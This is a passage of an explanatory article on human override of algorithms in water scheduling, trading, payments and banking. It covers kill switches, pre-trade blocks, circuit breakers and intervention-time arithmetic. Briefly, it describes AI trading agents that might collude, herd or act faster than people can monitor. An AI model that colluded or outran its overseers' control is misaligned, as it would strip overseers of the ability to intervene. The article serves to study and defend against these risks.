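# Human override of algorithms in finance, public services and infrastructure scheduling

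## What it means to depend on an algorithm and to override it

An algorithm is a procedure that turns inputs into an output by steps a computer can carry out. Stock markets, banks, power grids, bus companies, airlines and benefit offices all depend on such procedures. In most of these places, people used to do the work. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently does what a human formerly did.

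An override is a human act that stops, changes or replaces what an algorithm has decided or is doing. People usually keep the power to override, at least formally, and laws and company policies rely heavily on it. But using it is often not as simple as flipping a switch, partly because the people who remain no longer do the old job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. One of its reasons for caution is that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. An engineer who once ran the pumps now watches a screen while the pumps run, and so gets little practice at running them.

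### Advising, setting a default, acting alone

A hypothetical water company has a program that works out when its pumps should fill the tank above a town. The company can give the program three different roles without changing its code.

The company can use the program only for advice. The program produces a schedule each evening, and an engineer enters either that schedule or a different one into the pump controls. Engineers call this a human in the loop, because a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The company can instead make the program's schedule the default, so that it starts at six o'clock unless the engineer changes it first. Or it can run the program in a closed loop, where the program reads the tank level every minute and switches the pumps on and off without human approval.

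A default works exactly like a closed loop on a busy evening when nobody opens the schedule, even though it looks like advice. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output, and count a recommendation that applies automatically as a decision.

A tool meant only to advise can end up making the decision in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. The tool sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that organisations whose staff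 rely heavily on recommendations should presume that the decision is automated and supervise it accordingly. The Durham example alone is weak evidence, since officers may also follow a score because it is right. But the presumption seems sensible, because a program's role depends on how people use its output, and that can change over the years without anyone deciding that it should.

### Four kinds of override

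Suppose the engineer thinks the program is getting something wrong. She can do four quite different things about it.

The operator can stop the system. This is quick and doesn't require her to understand the fault, but it also stops the program's good decisions. She can instead change one decision, such as by keeping the second pump running tonight. For that she has to know which decision is wrong and have a better one ready. This method scales badly, because correcting ten thousand wrong benefit letters one at a time would take a person a year. She can also change the settings. If she raises the lowest permitted tank level from two metres to three, every later schedule changes. A single change can repair or spoil thousands of decisions, so she needs to know how the setting affects the result. Finally, she can run the pumps herself. This demands the most of her, because she needs skill, information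 about the network, and enough colleagues to keep the work going through the night.

A manager who claims that staff "can always override the system" could mean any of these. A benefits clerk may be able to correct one file but not the rule that produced the error in all the others. A control room may have a stop button but nobody left who can run the plant. The EDPS also warns that even when people have the right to step in, their tools for doing so are often inadequate, because many organisations configure their systems to favour automation over manual input.

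### Dependence, and why a stop button is not enough

Dependence on an algorithm is the loss of service that follows when somebody removes it. If S is the service an organisation delivers with the algorithm and F the service it can deliver without, dependence is the share that disappears:

D = 1 − F / S

Suppose the water company supplies 100,000 homes with the program running, and its engineers can supply 70,000 by hand. Its dependence on the program is then 30 percent. This figure applies only to a particular load and length of time. The same engineers might supply all 100,000 homes for one mild night but far fewer in the second week of a heatwave, when they are tired and demand is high.

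How much an organisation depends on a program is also separate from the program's role. A whole organisation can rely on an advisory forecast if nobody else can produce one, while a closed-loop controller may be easy to do without.

The fallback is the arrangement that delivers the service, often at a lower level, once the algorithm is off. Manual mode is the fallback in which people do the algorithm's work themselves. The fallback can also be an older, simpler machine. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, a guide for operators of plants and utilities, recommends that any process using AI have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote the guide with partners in five other countries, and NSA (2025), one of the American partners,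 announced it that December.

If there is no fallback, the pumps stop when the engineer stops the program, and the taps run dry by evening. Her override works in that the program stops, but it gives her no control over where the water goes. She can only choose between the program's way of supplying the town and no supply at all. An engineer who knows this beforehand will probably leave a misbehaving program running longer than she should.

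*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a September 2026 opinion article in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes between whether a person can stop or overrule the machine and whether the organisation can still do its essential work afterwards. It argues that operators stop practising the task, other channels of information disappear, and written procedures come to assume that the automated analysis is always available. Switching the system off then only removes something people have learned to need. The article argues from principle, without measurements, though CISA and ASD's ACSC also list this loss of manual skill among the risks of relying on AI.

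Accounts of human oversight tend to leave out how the service continues after someone overrides the system. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier academic work: the operator needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. All four could hold for the engineer with the dry taps, because they cover only a person's relation to the system. A fallback matters in proportion to the harm a pause would do, so the program that waters the company's lawns does not need one, since the lawns can go without water for a while.

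### The timing condition

A working fallback still does no good if people reach it too late. Two quantities decide this. Intervention time is how long people need to detect a fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. Time to harm runs from the start of the fault until nobody can prevent serious harm any more. Override works only if the first is shorter than the second:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time to harm

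Both clocks start with the fault itself. An alarm that sounds after four minutes has already used up four minutes.

Suppose the sensor in the water company's tank sticks at half full. The program, working in a closed loop, keeps pumping, and in 10 minutes the tank will overflow into the station's electrical room. The engineer notices after 2 minutes that something is wrong. She needs another 5 minutes to work out that the sensor is stuck, 3 to reach the duty manager and get permission, and 2 to close the inlet valve.

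2 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 12 minutes needed, 10 available

The room floods even though nobody made a mistake and the valve closed as it should. There are three ways to gain time. If the manager gives standing permission in advance, intervention time falls to 9 minutes. If the company fits smaller pumps, the tank fills more slowly and time to harm grows. If closing the inlet for half an hour hurts nobody, the engineer can close it first and look for the cause later, which takes 4 minutes with standing permission. A harmless way to stop is valuable because it lets people postpone diagnosis, the longest part of the intervention time.

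Nuclear engineers have long used this kind of calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a timeline that begins with the initiating event and ends when the action would no longer help. The wait for a cue, the time to diagnose the problem and form a response, and the time to carry it out must all fit within that span. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published a method that divides the time into only two phases, diagnosis (which includes choosing what to do) and action. For the diagnosis phase, it uses curves drawn from simulator exercises that relate the time available to operators' chance of success.

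Those curves matter because intervention times vary. Suppose the company has granted standing permission, so that the engineers' times are normally distributed with an average of 9 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The average satisfies the condition, but about 31 attempts in 100 will still overrun the 10 minutes and lose the electrical room.

The four-part sum also slightly understates the time large organisations need. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, also count the time spent checking that the alert is genuine, passing it up the hierarchy, and confirming afterwards that the danger is contained. They argue that operators should measure the whole interval, since a fast detector doesn't help if nobody can act on its alerts. They also describe a "speed-oversight gap", in which systems act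 faster than people can monitor and approve, so that a person holds authority in name but lacks effective control. The review is a qualitative synthesis, and they caution that its source counts don't measure how often such failures occur.

### Fixed rules, optimisation and learned models

None of this requires artificial intelligence in the sense most people now give the term. Many of the systems that people struggle to override follow fixed rules, for instance that a benefit stops when declared income passes a limit. Others use mathematical optimisation: people write down a goal and a set of constraints, and a solver searches for the plan that serves the goal best. The water company's evening schedule could come from a problem as small as this:

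minimise the sum of p(t) · x(t) over 24 hours, with the tank level L(t) always between L-min and L-max, where L(t+1) = L(t) + a · x(t) − d(t)

Here x(t) is 1 if the pump runs in hour t and 0 if it doesn't, p(t) is the cost of running it that hour, a is the water it adds, and d(t) is the water the town uses. The program doesn't learn from data. The engineer can change one decision by fixing a single x(t), or change a setting by raising L-min. But the water level carries over from hour to hour, so holding the pump off at three in the morning can disrupt the schedule for the rest of the day. One pump has 2^24 possible on-off schedules over 24 hours, or nearly 17 million.

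Lawyers disagree about whether such programs count as AI. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act exclude systems that only follow rules written by people and those that only speed up well-established optimisation methods, yet they list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects that the exclusion contradicts the Act's recital and that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, falls under the Act when organisations use it on people. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. The label makes no difference to the engineer with the overflowing tank, and the EDPS likewise counts decisions as automated whether or not AI produces them.

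Problems with learned models tend to take longer to diagnose than problems with written rules or constraints. A person can't read the patterns a model has extracted from data and see what it will do, and the model can grow less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models in industrial plants typically work close to the equipment, where they spot anomalies or forecast maintenance. Large language models, which generate text in answer to a prompt, typically sit in the higher-level business networks, as may AI agents, software that can also take actions by itself. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and consider language models almost certainly unfit for safety decisions. These limits are under pressure in 2026. Thapa and colleagues report that infrastructure organisations are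 adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for assuring it are maturing. AI trading agents and the FAA's SMART tool for air traffic are part of the same trend.

### What gets in the way

Override fails for different reasons in different sectors. In automated trading, losses can build faster than anyone can complete the four steps. Stopping a payment system often causes harm because people go unpaid. Electricity operators know the state of the grid largely through software, so if the software misreports it, they may diagnose the wrong fault or miss the fault entirely. Air traffic controllers can work with less automation, but they can handle only part of normal demand manually.

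Crew rosters and timetables are too complex to redo by hand because, as with the pump schedule, each change affects the others. In benefit offices, an official may see an error and have time to correct it but lack the authority. Some people who do have the authority follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, while others overrule a machine that was right.

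## Automated trading: when losses outrun human reaction

A trading program can place thousands of orders while people are still working out what has gone wrong. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026), which supervises the EU's financial markets, considers professional trading without such programs an exception.

EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a computer sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. A tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity or forwards a finished order to an exchange doesn't count. Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out. ESMA still considers this algorithmic trading, because the computer has chosen part of the order.

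### What a slow reaction costs

Suppose a fault makes a trading firm's program send 50 orders a second, each for €20,000 of shares the firm doesn't want. The firm then buys €1 million of unwanted shares every second. Having a trader approve each order would prevent this, but at 5 seconds an order, the trader could approve only 5,760 in an eight-hour day. The program sends that many in under two minutes. So the firm lets the program trade without approval and has people watch for trouble.

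If those people need 5 minutes to notice the fault, understand it and stop it, the firm ends up with €300 million of shares to sell again. Selling that many pushes the price down. If this costs the firm 2 percent of the shares' value, it loses €6 million:

loss = rate of buying × intervention time × cost of selling

€1 million per second × 300 seconds × 0.02 = €6 million

The 2 percent figure understates the losses of firms that respond slowly, because a larger holding usually costs more per share to sell. If the percentage grows in proportion to the holding, the loss grows with the square of the response time. A 10-minute response then costs €24 million, four times as much as a 5-minute response.

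How long staff have to step in depends on how much the firm can afford to lose. If that is €1 million, they have only 50 seconds, even if the loss stays at 2 percent of the value of the shares held. Training probably won't make them react that fast reliably. A limit that halts the program once it holds €10 million of shares keeps the loss to about €200,000, however long people take. Many trading controls therefore act without waiting for a person.

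### Checks before an order leaves the firm

A pension fund might ask its broker to sell a million shares at about €20 each. The broker's program would split this €20 million order (the parent order) into 200 child orders of €100,000 each and send them out over the day, so that the sale doesn't push the price down all at once.

Each order has to pass the broker's pre-trade controls before it reaches the exchange. Under RTS 6, the detailed EU rules for algorithmic trading, these include a price collar, which rejects an order priced too far from the market, and limits on an order's value and number of shares. The firm also has to limit how many messages it sends to the exchange and how many times a strategy can execute. ESMA expects a firm to apply all of these controls to every financial instrument it trades by algorithm, unless it can justify leaving one out. A firm can't rely on the exchange's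 own checks alone.

The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a similar rule. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with access to an exchange to have checks that reject orders beyond preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look like mistakes. Brokers must control these checks directly.

When a program splits a large order into smaller ones, checks on the child orders alone can miss an error in the parent order. If somebody at the broker types an extra zero, the parent order becomes €200 million and the program produces 2,000 child orders of €100,000, each of which looks normal. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as to the children. It also expects them to add up the child orders as they go out, in case the program gets into a loop and keeps selling after it has sold the whole amount.

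Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, suffered such a loop in August 2012. Knight had installed new software on all but one of the servers that routed its orders. On the remaining server, incoming orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using. The function no longer tracked how much of each parent order it had completed, so it kept sending child orders. Automatic emails had pointed to an error before the market opened, but Knight didn't treat them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

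Once trading began, the engineers wrongly blamed the new software and quickly removed it from the servers where it was working properly, while the program was still trading. This activated the old function there too, and the unwanted trades multiplied. Knight survived only with emergency money from investors and merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC penalised the firm for breaking Rule 15c3-5.

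### Warnings that a trader can dismiss

Pre-trade controls include hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't bypass it. A soft block works at a lower threshold, holding the order and alerting the trader, who can still send it. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory under RTS 6 and strongly recommends soft blocks.

If a trader or the trading desk can let a blocked order through, the control is only a soft block, even if the firm calls it a hard one. With a hard block, traders must not be able to change the limit themselves or avoid it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A colleague's consent is not enough either. Someone must first review the limit properly, and any change must involve the firm's risk management and compliance staff. ESMA wants firms to write the limit into the program itself where possible.

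Here a machine overrules a person, the reverse of the usual override. This makes sense because a trader who has just typed a wrong number believes it is right, and so may well dismiss a warning about it. In the standard example, from May 2022, a trader on Citigroup's London desk meant to sell a basket of shares but entered a vastly larger one. The bank's systems blocked part of the order. The trader dismissed the warnings about the rest, which went to a program that began selling it across European markets. By the time he cancelled the order, the program had sold far more than he had intended. Share prices in the Nordic countries fell sharply before recovering, and UK regulators later fined the bank.

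The trader's override stopped the selling, but only once he cancelled. A hard block on the size of the whole basket would not have required him to react.

The Nordic crash led ESMA and national supervisors to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built in such controls, but that practices often differed and weren't always robust. To keep traders from dismissing soft blocks by reflex, ESMA recommends requiring an active step to override them, such as entering the order's details again. It also recommends that repeated soft blocks alert the staff who monitor trading.

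This may help with typing errors. It probably helps less when warnings are frequent and usually wrong, because a trader who retypes 30 harmless orders a day will learn to retype the harmful one as well. So the thresholds matter as much as the form of the warning. Firms set their own thresholds, based on the instruments they trade and the risk they are willing to take. ESMA expects them to document their reasons, revise the thresholds periodically, and keep statistics on how often each control is triggered. A hard block that has never stopped an order may be well set or far too high to stop anything, and firms can find out only by testing it. The briefing isn't binding, but the RTS 6 rules it interprets are.

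### The firm's kill switch

Pre-trade controls check orders individually, so a program can still do a great deal of damage with orders that each pass. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time and to have a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk function that doesn't answer to that trader. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent. It also excludes the IT department, which lacks the power to challenge a trader. Independence matters for the decision step of intervention time because a desk that is making money from a program has a reason to delay intervening.

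After an alert, a firm can take milder steps than using the kill switch. It can stop one algorithm from trading one share, trading for one client, or trading at all. It can also cancel orders or withdraw from a market. These measures preserve more of the firm's business, but somebody has to know which algorithm is at fault. Knight's engineers didn't know, and would have done better to stop all the servers first.

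Even so, pressing the switch can lose the firm money, because it cancels outstanding orders but doesn't reverse completed trades. A market maker, for example, continuously offers to buy and sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose one has just bought €50 million of shares and is about to sell futures contracts to protect itself against a fall in price. If someone presses the switch before it sells the futures, the firm keeps the shares without the protection, and a 3 percent fall costs it €1.5 million. Stopping is much safer in trading than at the water company's pumping station, where it leaves the taps dry, but it still carries some risk, and staff may hesitate because they know this.

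Outsourcing can add another delay. Many firms use trading software that belongs to another company, and a firm that has to phone its supplier to stop a program takes longer to intervene. ESMA holds the trading firm fully responsible in such cases. The firm's contracts should allow it to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help.

There is some tension in the EU position, because ESMA also accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a supplier's system and may then meet some technical requirements through a contract in which the supplier promises to comply. Such a promise settles who is to blame afterwards but cannot stop an order, so the firm needs at least a way to cut its own connection to the market.

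When clients send orders to the exchange through a broker's systems, the broker must apply its own pre-trade controls to those orders, separate from any that the client uses. Only the broker may change its controls.

RTS 6 also requires firms to test that their systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages or trades of the previous six months. Otherwise, the surge of orders that makes a kill switch necessary could also slow the system that carries the cancellations, leaving the switch of little use.

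### Pauses that nobody has to order

Once an order reaches the exchange, the exchange runs the controls, not the firm. It may reject orders outside a permitted price range or pause trading in a single share. In the United States, a market-wide circuit breaker also halts all stock exchanges together when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by set percentages from the previous day's close. The largest of these falls ends trading for the day.

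| Control | Who runs it | What triggers it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft block | Trading firm | An order approaches a limit | The order, until the trader confirms it |
| Hard block | Trading firm | An order exceeds a limit | The order |
| Kill switch | Trading firm | Usually a decision by staff | All the firm's open and new orders |
| Price limit | Exchange | A price leaves its permitted range | One order, or trading in one share |
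| Market-wide circuit breaker | Exchanges together | A broad index falls by a set percentage | All trading in shares |

A circuit breaker reacts only to prices, so it pauses trading in the same way whether the cause is a faulty program, a war or a bank failure. Nobody has to diagnose the problem or decide what to do before trading stops, and people can use the pause to do both.

The flash crash of May 2010 is the best-known evidence that automatic trading pauses can work. US share prices and the futures based on them collapsed and mostly recovered within one afternoon. As prices fell, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading in a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500. The pause was too short for anyone to meet and discuss it. Buyers came back, and the contract's price began to rise again.

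One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway. The pause covered only the futures contract, and many individual shares kept falling, some to absurd prices. US regulators later introduced price limits for individual shares. A pause seems to work best when it covers everything that traders can use as a substitute.

### Programs that learn, and programs that act alike

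The controls described so far were developed mainly for programs that follow written rules. ESMA reports that some firms now produce trading signals with neural networks, generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Conventional algorithms then turn the signals into orders, often with no human intervention. EU trading rules don't mention AI specifically, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses can be reviewed each year. Existing duties still apply, so compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

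ESMA is particularly worried about gradual change. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, but a model may change through many small recalibrations, none of which seems to warrant a test. Suppose each weekly retraining raises a model's typical order size by 2 percent. After a year, its orders are 1.02^52, or about 2.8, times as large. Hard blocks still work because they check each order, however the model produced it. But the people monitoring the model have a harder job because what counts as normal has changed.

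Unlike models that only supply signals, AI agents can chain actions together and might devise a trading strategy as well as carry it out. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She also said that regulators' frameworks were not built with autonomous agents in mind. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

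Few firms seem to have handed trading over to agents yet. Breeden cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. A survey published in October 2026 by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, is consistent with this. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 105 firms answered the survey in full and 80 percent of those had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46 percent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 percent had systems with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services in general and describes only the firms that took part, so it can't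 show how much trading is done by agents.

Regulators worry more about many agents doing the same thing at once than about a single runaway agent. For example, 200 firms might each let an agent sell up to €50 million of government bonds without further approval. If bad news led every agent to sell the maximum, they would offer €10 billion of bonds within moments, without any firm exceeding its limit. Each firm's monitoring staff would see their own agent behaving sensibly and have no reason to press a kill switch.

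In November 2026, Business Quarter reports, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or interact with one another. This could cause harm even if every agent works as intended. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, but wants safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give them. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control both individual agents and how they interact.

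Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, has followed the question for longer. In May 2024, his *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) examined how firms' use of AI models might endanger financial stability. His concern was what he called deep trading agents, which operate semi-autonomously and may be hard for human traders to understand fully, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Such agents might worsen market swings or collude in ways that escape detection. Hall warned that firms' heads of trading would be held accountable for the results.

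In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, MNI, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These statements are compatible, since the first was about conditions at the time and the second about what agents could do.

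American officials have similar concerns. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports a November 2026 speech in which Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned of herd-like trading and self-learning algorithms that could manipulate markets. About 87 percent of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. That figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents in particular, because the respondents were also thinking of cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' share prices.

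International guidance remains general. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which central banks and regulators coordinate, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, the FSB's work includes 12 practices, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. These would mostly improve each firm's control over its own systems. That is useful, but it doesn't address the risk of 200 well-run agents selling together.

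### Do AI agents herd?

There is little evidence on whether agents would sell together. In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a complaint by Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, including tests for herding.

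One of these efforts is *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on large language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The BIS wants to compare them with simpler agents that follow fixed rules, identify what makes their behaviour correlated, and see whether they amplify price movements under stress. It will also explore interventions. The project was still under way in June 2026.

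In other experiments, researchers gave language models classic tests of herding among investors. The models relied mainly on private information and decided more rationally than people do, which would make herding less likely. But when the researchers guided the models to maximise profit, they could induce them to herd in cases where herding was profitable. Trading firms want profit, so this second result may be closer to how they would use an agent.

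The type of AI also seems to affect herding. In another simulation, agents that had learned by trial and error withdrew their money too readily when there was a risk of default. Agents based on language models had more varied beliefs, which made them less predictable but also less likely to act together. Results from simulated markets may not carry over to real ones, where firms choose their own models, instructions and limits, but they suggest that herding depends on design choices that firms and regulators could influence.

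### A kill switch for the whole market

Breeden suggested that research could explore guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A switch for AI in general could cover much more than trading.

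The argument for a market-wide switch starts from the 200 bond-selling agents. No single firm can see the combined selling, and none has the power or incentive to stop the others. A firm that withdraws alone gives up its chance to sell while the others keep selling. Existing circuit breakers would respond only after prices had fallen a long way. An authority that could see agents starting to act in step might intervene earlier. If it could stop only the agents, human traders could keep trading.

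The first problem is who would press the switch. An exchange can see the orders on its own market but not those elsewhere. A regulator has wider authority but probably less immediate information, and it has no power over markets abroad. Whoever holds the switch must detect unusual selling, work out whether AI or real news is behind it, and take responsibility for closing a market. Trading firms struggle to complete these steps in time even for their own programs. Supporters can reply that the authorities should agree on an automatic trigger beforehand, which would solve the problem of speed but would be very close to a circuit breaker.

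Stopping only the agents is also difficult. ESMA's account of AI trading implies that AI often acts earlier in the process and a conventional algorithm sends the orders, so an exchange may not know which orders originated with AI. Firms could label those orders, but someone would have to decide whether an order counts as AI-originated when a model suggested the trade, a person approved it and an ordinary program chose the price.

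A warning system can also raise false alarms. Suppose a genuine AI meltdown happens on one trading day in ten years, or one in about 2,500, and the system always catches it but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. Over the ten years it will stop the market about 26 times, and about 25 of those stops will be mistakes. Each mistake may prevent a pension fund from raising cash or a company from protecting itself against a price change. The people in charge of the switch would soon learn to distrust the warning, and might then ignore the real one. Making the stop gentler helps a great deal, because pausing the market for a minute 25 times in ten years would do far less harm than closing it for 25 days.

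A switch might also remove buyers. If agents come to supply many of the standing offers to buy, as Hall's concern about liquidity suggests they could, stopping them in a falling market leaves the remaining sellers with fewer buyers. A selective stop could therefore deepen the fall it was meant to end. A halt for everyone avoids this problem, but it also stops sound trading.

Finally, traders may rush to sell because they expect a halt. Somebody who had planned to sell tomorrow has good reason to sell now if the market might close in ten minutes. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold. The usual example is China, where regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016 and suspended it the same month, after it had halted steeply falling markets. The threshold for closing the market for the day was close to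 the threshold for the first pause, so when trading resumed, investors had strong reason to sell before a small further fall closed the market.

The Chinese case doesn't show that halts are harmful in general, because share prices there were already falling for other reasons and nobody can say exactly how much of the selling the breaker caused. Wider gaps between thresholds reduce the incentive to rush to sell. Short pauses do too, because a trader who expects the market to reopen within minutes loses little by waiting. A regulator could also keep the trigger secret or leave it to judgement, so that traders can't rush to sell before a known threshold is reached. But traders who suspect that an official is about to halt trading may still sell early, and AI agents might learn to recognise the signs sooner than people do.

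This evidence favours short automatic pauses over a switch that an official presses. A pause can begin before anyone has diagnosed the problem, and it does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. It also gives each firm a more manageable task, which is to check what its agents were doing and use its own kill switch on any it no longer trusts before the exchange reopens. Firms still need staff who can judge an agent's behaviour within minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's article *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* describes November 2026 guidance in which the FCA asks for something similar. Firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and that they have the controls to manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations".

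## Payments and bank processing: when stopping is itself the harm

Pressing a kill switch usually stops most of the damage at a trading firm, but stopping a bank's payment system causes damage. Wages, pensions and payments for shares fall due on a particular day, and the people expecting them have often promised the money to somebody else. A worker whose wages don't arrive on Friday may miss her rent, and her landlord may then miss a mortgage payment.

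Engineers call a condition a safe state if people can leave a system in it without harm growing. A payment system has no easy safe state. A bank that holds payments back leaves people unpaid, but if it lets them through unchecked, it may pay the wrong people or pay twice, and getting the money back is slow.

The harm from a stop depends on its timing as well as its length. A two-hour stop in the morning hurts hardly anyone if the payments still go out by evening, but the same stop just before Friday's last deadline can delay them until Monday. So operators can sometimes gain time by postponing the deadline, if the banks can stay open late too.

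### How banks pay one another

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the banks have to move money between themselves. For large or urgent payments in euro they use T2, which the European Central Bank (ECB) runs with the euro area's national central banks. T2 moves money between the accounts that banks hold at their central banks. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, T2 settled an average of 431,067 payments a day that year, worth about €1.9 trillion in total. At that rate, T2 moves a sum equal to the euro area's annual output in about eight working days. Half the payments were for less than €6,770, so ordinary people and small firms depend on it too.

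If the paying bank has enough money in its account, T2 settles the payment immediately. If it doesn't, the payment joins a queue, where its place depends on whether the bank marked it urgent, high or normal. Banks can also reserve part of their balance for important payments, or cancel a payment that is still in the queue. These are overrides of single decisions, and they work only while T2 is running. T2 rejects any payment still in the queue at the end of the day.

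A queue can get stuck even when nobody is short of money overall. Suppose banks A, B and C each hold 10. A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 100. No bank can pay first, because each has only 10. But if all three payments settle at the same instant, every bank pays 100, receives 100 and still holds 10:

10 − 100 + 100 = 10

*Balancing the Payment System* (2020) calls it gridlock when several payments can't settle individually but can settle simultaneously. Many interbank systems use programs that look for such sets of payments. These programs are called liquidity-saving mechanisms because settling payments together reduces the money banks need in their accounts.

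A clerk with a pencil could solve the case of three equal debts. Suppose instead that B owes C only 95 and C owes A only 85. A would now end up with 10 − 100 + 85, or −5, so the three payments can't settle together. They can if the program finds a fourth bank, D, which holds 20 and owes A 20. In general, the program has to solve a problem like this:

maximise the sum of v(k) · x(k), where for every bank: balance + money in − money out ≥ 0

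Here v(k) is the value of payment k, and x(k) is 1 if it settles now and 0 if it waits. Forty waiting payments form 2^40 possible sets, or about 1.1 trillion. The order of payments also matters when they settle one after another. *Improving the Efficiency of Payments Systems Using Quantum Computing* (2022) proposes an algorithm that tries to search all orders for the ones that need the least money. Fifteen payments have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so practical programs use shortcuts to find a good answer, which may not be the best one.

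Staff couldn't replace T2 even if they ignored gridlock and handled each payment individually. At one minute per payment, an average day's payments would take about 7,200 hours of work, or 900 people working eight hours each. They would also have to share one up-to-date record of every account, because each payment changes how much the paying bank has left for the next. Adding more staff would make that record harder to maintain.

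The search for matching payments is easier to replace than the record of who holds what, because extra money also lets the payments settle. If the central bank lends A 90 for a few minutes, A can pay B, B can pay C, C can pay A, and A can repay the loan. T2 offers this credit interest-free during the day, against collateral. In 2025 banks needed it for less than 2 percent of the value they settled, because most had plenty of money in their accounts. When money is plentiful, a central bank could probably do without the search for a while, but it can't do without the record.

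### Overnight batches and the failure of June 2012

Banks leave much of their processing until evening, when software called a batch scheduler queues the day's updates to customers' accounts and makes sure they run in the right order. If a customer has £50, is due £1,500 in wages and owes £900 in rent, processing the rent first makes her overdrawn.

The RBS Group, which owned Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), NatWest and Ulster Bank, lost control of this process in June 2012. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014), NatWest and Ulster Bank shared a scheduler, while RBS had its own. Engineers upgraded the shared scheduler on Sunday 17 June. During Monday night's run the mainframe slowed and several batches failed, but specialists re-ran them by typing in commands and finished the work that night. On Tuesday the engineers went back to the old version.

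This reversal turned a minor problem into a major failure. The engineers had tested reversing the standard upgrade, but the version they installed contained an extra patch that wasn't compatible with the old software. Their tests also hadn't used realistic volumes of data. Many jobs failed to appear in the queues, and staff had to load them by hand. By Wednesday morning they had largely finished NatWest's batch, but not Ulster Bank's. By Thursday Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, so one day's processing began before the previous day's had ended, and the two interfered with each other.

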